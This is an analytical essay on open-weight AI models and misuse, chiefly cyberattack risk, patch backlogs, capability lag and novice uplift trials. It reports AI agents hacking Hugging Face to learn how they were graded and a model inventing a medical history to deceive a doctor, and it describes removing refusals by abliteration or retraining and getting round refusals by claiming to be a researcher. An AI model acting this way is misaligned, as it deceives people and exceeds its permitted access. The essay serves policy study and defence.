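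*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to find out how they were being graded. The incident shows that software can complete a chain of digital steps that nobody asked it to attempt, but these were a leading company's agents, so it doesn't show that a model on a home computer could do the same.

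The "low" rating for finding software flaws also dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not upset the balance. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders the question after "Black October", when researchers disclosed a large number of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Lambert regards the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. Defenders can start to fix a flaw once it is disclosed, so the disclosures are better evidence of an increase in discovery than of an increase in damage from attacks. Still, an analyst who repeated the exercise now could not simply assume that the balance is stable.

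Some sceptics argue instead that it is too late to control access. A 2026 draft on AI security policy at Educated Guesswork, the engineer Eric Rescorla's site, states that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks and that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. That may be a good reason to concentrate on limiting the damage, but it doesn't show that access is harmless, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models add little.

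The argument about obstacles doesn't apply to careless owners, because someone who gives an agent a mailbox and a set of passwords has already given it everything it needs to cause an accident.

### What people gain from open models

The case for openness also rests on its benefits, and the most distinctive is privacy. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company, and a household can do the same with an agent that reads the family's email. This benefit can't be separated from the main risk, because running a model locally hides an attacker's questions as well as a patient's records.

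Open models also make their users less dependent on a few companies. Only the developer of a hosted model decides what it may say, but users of an open-weight model can change its behaviour to suit their own language, profession or values. Kapoor and colleagues note that when many products rely on one model, they may all fail in the same way. Open models could reduce that danger if users adapt them in different ways, but not if everyone runs the same popular one unchanged.

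Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside. They also need models that stay available, because companies regularly retire hosted ones, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Safeguards can also interfere with research. One group that wanted to simulate online behavior, including abusive behavior, used models without safety filters because most hosted models would have suppressed the results. Some questions require more than the weights. To trace the source of a model's biases, for instance, researchers need its training data, which many open developers don't publish.

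Open weights increase competition more among the firms that use models than among those that make them. A small firm can build a product on an open model without paying to train its own, but training is still expensive. Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of graphics-processor time, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Open weights therefore do little to reduce chipmakers' market power.

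Restricting the most capable models would reduce some of these benefits more than others. Under the tiered release that the Centre for Future Generations proposes, approved scientists could still study the weights, so much of the research could continue. But a clinic that wanted to keep patient records on its own computers would have to use an older or smaller model, which might be good enough for summarising notes but not for difficult diagnoses.

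## The case for preparing for spread instead of trying to stop it

A third group accepts that capable models will make some people more dangerous but doubts that anyone can stop the models from spreading, so it would focus on making targets harder to attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early academic version of this argument, defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper proposes adaptation to complement controls on models, not replace them.

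Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and questions restrictions on models like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks such restrictions can't hold for long, because ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model and open-weight models are improving quickly. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Uren doubts that refusals help much. One hacker who broke into at least 14 companies simply claimed to be testing their security with permission. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to plan for a world where everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk.

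Uren was responding to NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued jointly on 22 June. They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months, and they ask boards and executives to do five things:

1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be online.
2. Install security updates faster.
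3. Deal with old systems that no longer get updates.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems.
5. Rehearse for a breach.

The agencies admit that none of this is new. Their statement doesn't address who should have access to models, and a government could follow all five points while still restricting releases. Uren also infers that the agencies believe governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users, which goes further than the statement does.

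### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why restrictions on access weaken with time. Training the best model costs more every year, while matching any given level of ability costs less. A government that wants to watch the frontier therefore has only a few large companies to follow, but one that wants to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has more people to watch each year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was under suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly notes that nuclear controls were enormously expensive but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Controls on model weights lack that advantage because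 the weights are only a file.

Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly see that the ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. Better forecasting can therefore make the buffer start earlier, and delaying releases can make it last longer. Toner supports limited delays for this reason, so she and Uren disagree about whether restricting access is worthwhile. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel also favor combining preparation with stronger safeguards and common standards for release.

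Mythos gave defenders a head start of about five months. Anthropic shared it with companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Help Net Security. They and other partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws before Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models' lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

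For any one flaw, the buffer is long enough if

time to find it + time to fix it + time to release the fix + time to install it < length of the buffer.

AI has greatly shortened the search. The other steps still depend largely on people, and Toner accepts that they may take too long. She also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

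### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Firefox is an example of this going well. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Its updates reach hundreds of millions of people, and most of them don't need to know what was wrong.

Unlike Mozilla, which has paid security staff, much other open-source software depends on a few volunteers, and repairs to it have fallen behind. The table compares the May counts in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* with the counts Anthropic (2026) published in November, which cover more projects.

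| Flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some describe bugs that maintainers see no need to fix.

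*Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a single serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix, which would fit easily into a five-month buffer. The difficulty is the backlog, because some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports and outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November. They confirmed 94% of those, so many of the unchecked ones are probably real too.

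Attackers with an equally capable model can search the same code. The security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Those flaws were found without Anthropic's help, and an attacker might find others the same way.

A more lasting defence is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Ordinary testing tries many inputs and looks for crashes, while a proof covers every input within stated limits. These proofs used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components used to build other programs. Claude turned existing tests into exact statements of what must never happen, then proved them in a form a computer could check. OpenNET (2026),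 a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs the tests had missed.

Within the limits of such a proof, an attacker gains nothing from a better model, because there is no flaw to find. But the limits are fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB and a simulated computer with a RISC-V processor, a type that few home computers use. They show that the test programs won't crash, but not that a website will never log in the wrong person. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now describing correctly what the software should do. Their employer sells that kind of work, but the point holds for any proof.

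### When a fix reveals the flaw

Repairing software can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix some time before they ship the new version. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone can study the changed code to work out what was wrong. Exploiting the gap used to take rare expertise or access to a restricted model, so few attackers could do it.

Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without expert help. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes their experiment on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the release date. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without a further click.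 GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The low price doesn't include the cost of preparation. Epoch spent over $100,000 in all, partly on building a realistic offline environment for the tests. A novice would have to repeat that work or get it from someone else, although attack software is easy to copy once it exists. Epoch also used the model through companies' online services instead of running it locally. Those companies could have intervened, but none did, and the model never refused, because the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

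The experiment also shows that layered defences help. To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch told Mozilla about it, and the fix released on 27 October should make similar attacks harder. Epoch spent about another $100,000 on attacks against Google's Chrome without success, though Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

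Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose fixes become public at a steady rate and each one ships in the next update. An attacker who needs two days to turn a public fix into an exploit could then exploit 5/7 of the flaws, or 71%, before their fixes ship. For an attacker who needs 12 hours, the figure is 93%. Daily updates would reduce these figures to zero and 50%. Developers could also keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, which closes this gap without faster releases.

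Secrecy doesn't protect people who are slow to update, because the update can reveal the flaw. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos studied 21 updates to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the computer. The first demonstration of a flaw took 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Real-world attacks also start quickly. Digital Today cites a Google report in which attacks on Langflow began 20 hours after the flaw became public, and attacks on Marimo began in under 10 hours. Those cases show how little time defenders have, but not whether the attackers used AI.

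### Who is left out

Most cyberattacks use flaws that have a fix the victim hasn't installed. Large organisations can be slow to update because they test updates first and may have to shut systems down to install them. Anthropic notes that business software can take many weeks or months to update. A small firm may have nobody responsible for installing updates. A programmer who writes as jyn thinks getting fixes installed is the hard part, and complains that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for defenders have become paid products. Free repairs to open-source software still help small firms if the products they use include the repaired code and they install the updates. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began one such repair effort, Patch the Planet, in June.

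Households are well protected where updates are automatic, as they are in most browsers. But the maker of an old router or camera may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. Computers lose support too. Support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, according to a notice above *Firefox Security?*, a thread on Mozilla's help forum. Tools that find flaws faster could make maintained devices safer but abandoned ones more dangerous, because finding a flaw that nobody will fix mainly helps attackers.

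Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organisations might use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. That could help secure some abandoned business software. Someone would still have to check that the repairs hadn't broken anything, and the firms with the oldest systems may be the least able to do so.

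Governments sometimes clean up machines whose owners haven't. Uren reports that Dutch police removed malicious software from 14,971 websites in June, and that Canada's intelligence service obtained a warrant to remove it from devices including home routers. The benefits may not last, since the criminal tool Bumblebee was back within five months of an earlier police operation. Even after a router is cleaned, the flaw that let the attacker in remains until someone repairs or replaces the device.

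### Software can be patched

The case for preparation is strongest in computer security because a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. One fix can protect about 200 million Firefox users within days. A vaccine is the closest medical equivalent, but someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose, and it can't reverse deaths that have already happened.

Preparing for a biological attack therefore has to begin before anyone knows which disease to expect. Toner suggests vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring of outbreaks. Like Petropoulos and colleagues, she also wants companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders. Screening also restricts access, but to materials instead of models. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can detect misuse of a model running in an attacker's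 home, but screening can still work in that case.

Reputations are even harder to protect, because taking down a fake sexual image doesn't make people forget it. There is also no buffer left, since the image generators are already in circulation. Preparing for this harm mostly means responding quickly and supporting the victim.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when a fix is released, but users are protected only once they install it. A better measure would be the time until 50%, 90% and 99% of installations have the fix, with separate figures for large firms, small firms and households. The slowest 1% matters because attackers can search the whole internet for machines that are still vulnerable. Defenders would be ahead on this measure if these times fell below the time attackers need to exploit a published fix.

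The flaws that defenders found during the five-month buffer would provide a more direct test. Researchers could compare those fixed before GLM-5.3's release with equally serious ones fixed later, and count how many in each group attackers exploited. If attackers exploited far fewer in the first group, that would suggest the buffer had helped.

Comparing losses at small and large firms would show whether the protection reached everyone. Reported losses alone could be misleading, because small firms may pay a ransom quietly or never discover a theft. An annual survey of the same sample of firms, including uninsured ones, would be more reliable. If losses rose among small firms while large ones stayed safe, the buffer would have protected mainly the organisations that could afford to use it.

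## How capable home-run models are, and whether their safeguards last

How long defenders have to prepare depends on the capability lag, the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Most published figures for this lag are for the largest open-weight models, which need a server, and models that fit on a home computer are further behind.

### The largest open-weight models

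The most detailed tests of hacking ability come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older hosted models.

The first test had 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI grades the tasks by who could typically solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was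 five months older.

The second test was a complete attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

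AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if failures are partly due to chance. A model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail at the same step each time.

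AISI notes that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they would probably do worse against a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. It has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it didn't know how to do the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

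A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had recorded. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights. Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

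Other measurements vary with the test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, but overall only similar to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind hosted models. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that would put it level with hosted models from January or February, before Mythos. But Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3's hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. Whether defenders' head start is already over therefore depends partly on which benchmark one trusts.

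Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, compared with its October 2025 estimate of around three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a longer lag on benchmarks whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data, so the shortest estimates may understate the lag.

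| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking; overall | about 4 months; about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks; private benchmarks | 4–6 months; 8–10 months |

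These figures don't show what a home computer can do. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even stored at 4 bits each, its weights take up 160 GB, five times the memory of the largest gaming graphics card.

### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best gaming graphics card could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate used general measures such as science questions and people's ratings of chatbot replies. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

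That estimate is now old, but scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on Epoch's index of general ability. It is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, whose weights would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3. By this measure, a model that fits on a 24 GB card was ten to twelve months behind.

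The best hosted model of the same month, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6, nearly 12 points more. That difference is considerable, since Epoch describes a gap of 8 points as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The update is only rough, because Epoch's margin of error for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, which would allow a much shorter lag. An owner would also have to run a compressed copy, which might do worse than the hosted version.

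If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would fit on a gaming card around spring 2027. That date is little more than a guess, because the hacking tests above covered only large models. Long attacks are also especially hard to run on a home computer, because the agent has to keep track of everything it has tried, and that record has to share the card's memory with the model's weights.

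### Small models that operate a phone

A one-year lag matters little for tasks that were already easy a year ago. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents that use a phone as a person does, by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. They collected 144 kinds of misuse, including harassment, fake reviews and fraud, from Chinese regulations and published cases, and turned them into tasks in 27 commercial apps.

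Five models attempted 50 of the tasks on a real phone. A person approved each action and blocked the last harmful one, such as pressing "send", so that nobody was hurt. A larger group of models worked through recordings of all 144 tasks. Scores on the recordings are lower because a model fails as soon as it departs from the recorded steps, even if its own steps would have worked.

| Model | Success on a real phone | Success on recordings | Refusals on recordings | Seconds per task |
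|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (local) | 78% | 49% | 0% | 58 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (local) | not tested | 33% | 0% | 44 |
| AutoGLM-Phone (local) | 96% | 30% | 0% | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | 86% | 40% | 5% | 320 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro (hosted) | 78% | 27% | 8% | 272 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (hosted) | not tested | 34% | 15% | 229 |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 6% | 6% | 38% | 204 |

GUI-Owl (8 billion parameters) and UI-TARS (7 billion) each run on one consumer graphics card. They did about as well as the hosted models that seldom refuse. GPT-5.4 did badly mainly because it refused tasks, including 38 of the 50 on the real phone. The small models were also faster than the researchers, who averaged 78 seconds per task.

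Sun and colleagues conclude that small models may already be good enough for automated misuse on a large scale. Their experiment supports the claim about automation better than the claim about scale. For tasks such as posting abuse under many people's posts, they counted two posts as a success. A fraudster would need to send thousands of messages, and the platform might close the account long before then. Some of the tasks would also be legal in many countries. More than a tenth belong to a category that includes showing off wealth and arguing against marriage.

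The fraud results are the most worrying. GUI-Owl completed 68% of the recorded fraud tasks, more than any hosted model, because fraud on the screen is often just sending an ordinary message, which a weak model can do.

In the same experiment, the researchers asked GUI-Owl whether each task was harmful, and it correctly identified 69% of the harmful ones. When they told it to carry out the same tasks, it refused none. One possible reason is that developers teach models to refuse mostly through questions and answers, and models don't apply that training when they operate a phone. Another is that later training in using a phone weakened the model's tendency to refuse. The researchers got GUI-Owl to refuse about 65% of the tasks by strengthening its internal signals linked to harm, but a person who runs the model at home can leave that change out.

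### Which safeguards survive a release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer screen every request, ban users or fix a weakness in every copy. The model's trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with every copy, since users can switch off any screening program the developer publishes alongside the model.

Those trained refusals are uneven even before anyone tampers with them. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. The test was easy for the models because testers made a single request each time and didn't argue with refusals. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. About a third of all answers gave more help with a weapon or an attack than a web search would.

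The models complied 17% of the time when the user openly wanted to cause harm, but 42% of the time when the user made the same technical request while claiming to be a researcher. They also recognised some subjects much better than others, refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but helping with roughly two-thirds of those about planning an operation or avoiding detection.

Tech Against Terrorism found a clear divide between original and modified models, but not between open and hosted ones. Claude, a hosted model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were both among the safest. The two modified models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two is a small sample, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or useless, but it is hardly surprising that modified models complied more.

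SaferAI, a non-profit, gave an unmodified GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both harmless and harmful applications, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark. AISI's results with open-weight models were similar to SaferAI's. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied when asked again a few times. CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed, and noted that people who host the model themselves can get around them.

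Refusing everything has drawbacks too, because security teams have to attack their own systems to find weak points and can't use a model that refuses every such request. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. SaferAI's result shows that GLM-5.2 doesn't distinguish attackers from defenders, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 distinguishes them well.

Hosted models can fail badly too. In a separate trial by Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history to get an online doctor's prescription for a product the user wanted as an ingredient for a poison. Anthropic can look for such cases and change the model for everyone, while Z.ai can do that only for people who use its own service.

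### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model gets most of its knowledge from the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of words. Refusals come from a much shorter later stage, which changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Researchers have found that refusal depends on a fairly narrow pattern in the model's internal calculations. Someone with the weights can suppress that pattern, a method known as abliteration, or train the model on new examples until it stops refusing.

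Removing a model's refusals used to take an expert. Free software now automates it and can finish in minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Most people don't even need the software, because they can download a copy that someone else has modified. Removing refusals can make a model somewhat less capable, but usually not enough to make it useless.

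*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models on requests for help with activities such as crime and election disinformation. The original models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified versions with 80.0%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion, although smaller models contain less knowledge.

The same study made one of the first systematic counts of modified models on Hugging Face. By October 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories, or download pages, by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". More than half offered the model in a format designed for home computers. But the search also included "roleplay", which would pick up models made for interactive fiction, and it would miss modified models that weren't labelled as such. The count may also include the same model several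 times in different formats.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more than 11,000 by tracing how models on the site derive from one another, which can catch models whose names don't show they were modified. WYSU cites Hugging Face's listings for a count of over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, but this covers only models modified by abliteration. WYSU attributes the claim that abliterated models now outnumber other modified ones to NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, which has published its own brief on these models (NCITE, 2026).

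All the counts show that modified models are easy to find, but none shows how many people use them or how many use them to cause harm. Hugging Face's download figures don't show this either, because one person may download the same model many times. Some users want pornography or fiction, and others are security researchers or police officers simulating an attack.

Z.ai acknowledges that users can remove its safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Z.ai and the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a single modified copy can spread to many users. They expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced people, because running and retraining such models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Those requirements are a much smaller obstacle for a model that fits on a gaming graphics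 card.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues note that retraining a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. An owner who adapts a model to a local dialect or a trade might therefore make it less safe without realising.

### Removing the knowledge instead

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, developers could try to keep that knowledge out of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews two ways of doing this.

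The first is to filter the training data, which means the developer removes documents about, say, dangerous pathogens before training begins. In one of the most successful experiments, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the model resisted thousands of steps of retraining on the missing subject. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.) O'Brien led that experiment and helped write the review, but other groups have also found that filtering greatly reduces a model's knowledge of biological threats.

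The cheap filter also removed many harmless documents, and a version of filtering that researchers tried on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, didn't work. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best for whole areas of science and less well for narrow topics or attitudes, such as a willingness to insult people. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

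The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien's team gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An agent with a web browser could look for such a paper itself. A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding the right paper and noticing mistakes in it, as a human novice would be, but researchers have not tested this directly in large models.

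The second approach is tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of retraining steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, which gives people a reason to choose a different model.

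Even several thousand training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle might be finding suitable training data. This could make it hard to teach a model an obscure and dangerous laboratory technique, but it matters much less for removing ordinary refusals, because examples of a model complying are easy to write.

Developers rarely test whether a model can be retrained for harm before they release it. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported doing so. Z.ai used its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 partly to strengthen the model's controls, according to Axios, but extra refusal training would not stop someone from training the refusals out.

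### Tests on home hardware

AISI could give a much clearer picture of the lag for home users by repeating its 70 tasks and its simulated attack with the best model that fits on a 24 GB card, compressed as an owner would run it. It could test both the original model and a copy with the refusals removed. If the modified copy got just as far, removing the refusals would not have reduced the model's ability to carry out the attack. If the small model completed the short tasks but got stuck early in the simulated network, the one-year lag in general ability would understate how far home users are from a complete attack.

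Showing that a safeguard lasts requires a test by people who did not design it. An outside team could try to raise a filtered model's performance on dangerous biology to that of an unfiltered model of the same size, with a fixed budget of perhaps $1,000 and a week's work. They should do this once with the model offline and once with it using a web browser. If the filter held in both cases, it would survive release. If it held only offline, it would protect against misuse of the model as a chatbot but not as an agent.

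## What experiments show about AI help for novices

The dispute about access is mostly about what an untrained person can do with a model. Measuring that takes experiments with people, because test scores only show what a model can do by itself. So far, AI has helped novices much more with digital work than with physical work, and agents have done far better than chatbots.

### How an uplift trial works

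Researchers recruit people without the relevant training and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group may use the internet but not AI, and the other group may use both. Everyone attempts the same tasks. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be about equally talented and patient, so a large enough difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A result that isn't significant (a null result) may mean that the AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely their laboratory trial was to detect a benefit. The trial had about 76 people in each group, and 6.6% of those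 without AI succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the group with AI would have succeeded, but the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. A null result from such a trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence against a moderate one.

### Novice hackers with chatbots

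AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading hosted models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

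The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. They formed three chains, each a complete attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the effects on completing a chain were generally not significant. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group, and 18 points would be only about seven people.

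Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and comparing only the people who finished loses the benefit of random assignment. For example, AI may have helped some slower people to finish, which would make it look less useful than it was.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them enough basic skill or motivation to get started, but helped less after that. This could still matter outside a trial, where many people with a passing interest in hacking presumably give up at the beginning.

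Refusals were also an obstacle. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A modified model would have avoided these refusals, so the trial may slightly understate what the same models could do without safeguards. The trial is also a rough guide to what a home chatbot can offer now, because a model that fits on a 24 GB graphics card is about level with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

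### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's null result was soon out of date. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers' prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only occasionally, mostly when a program hung.

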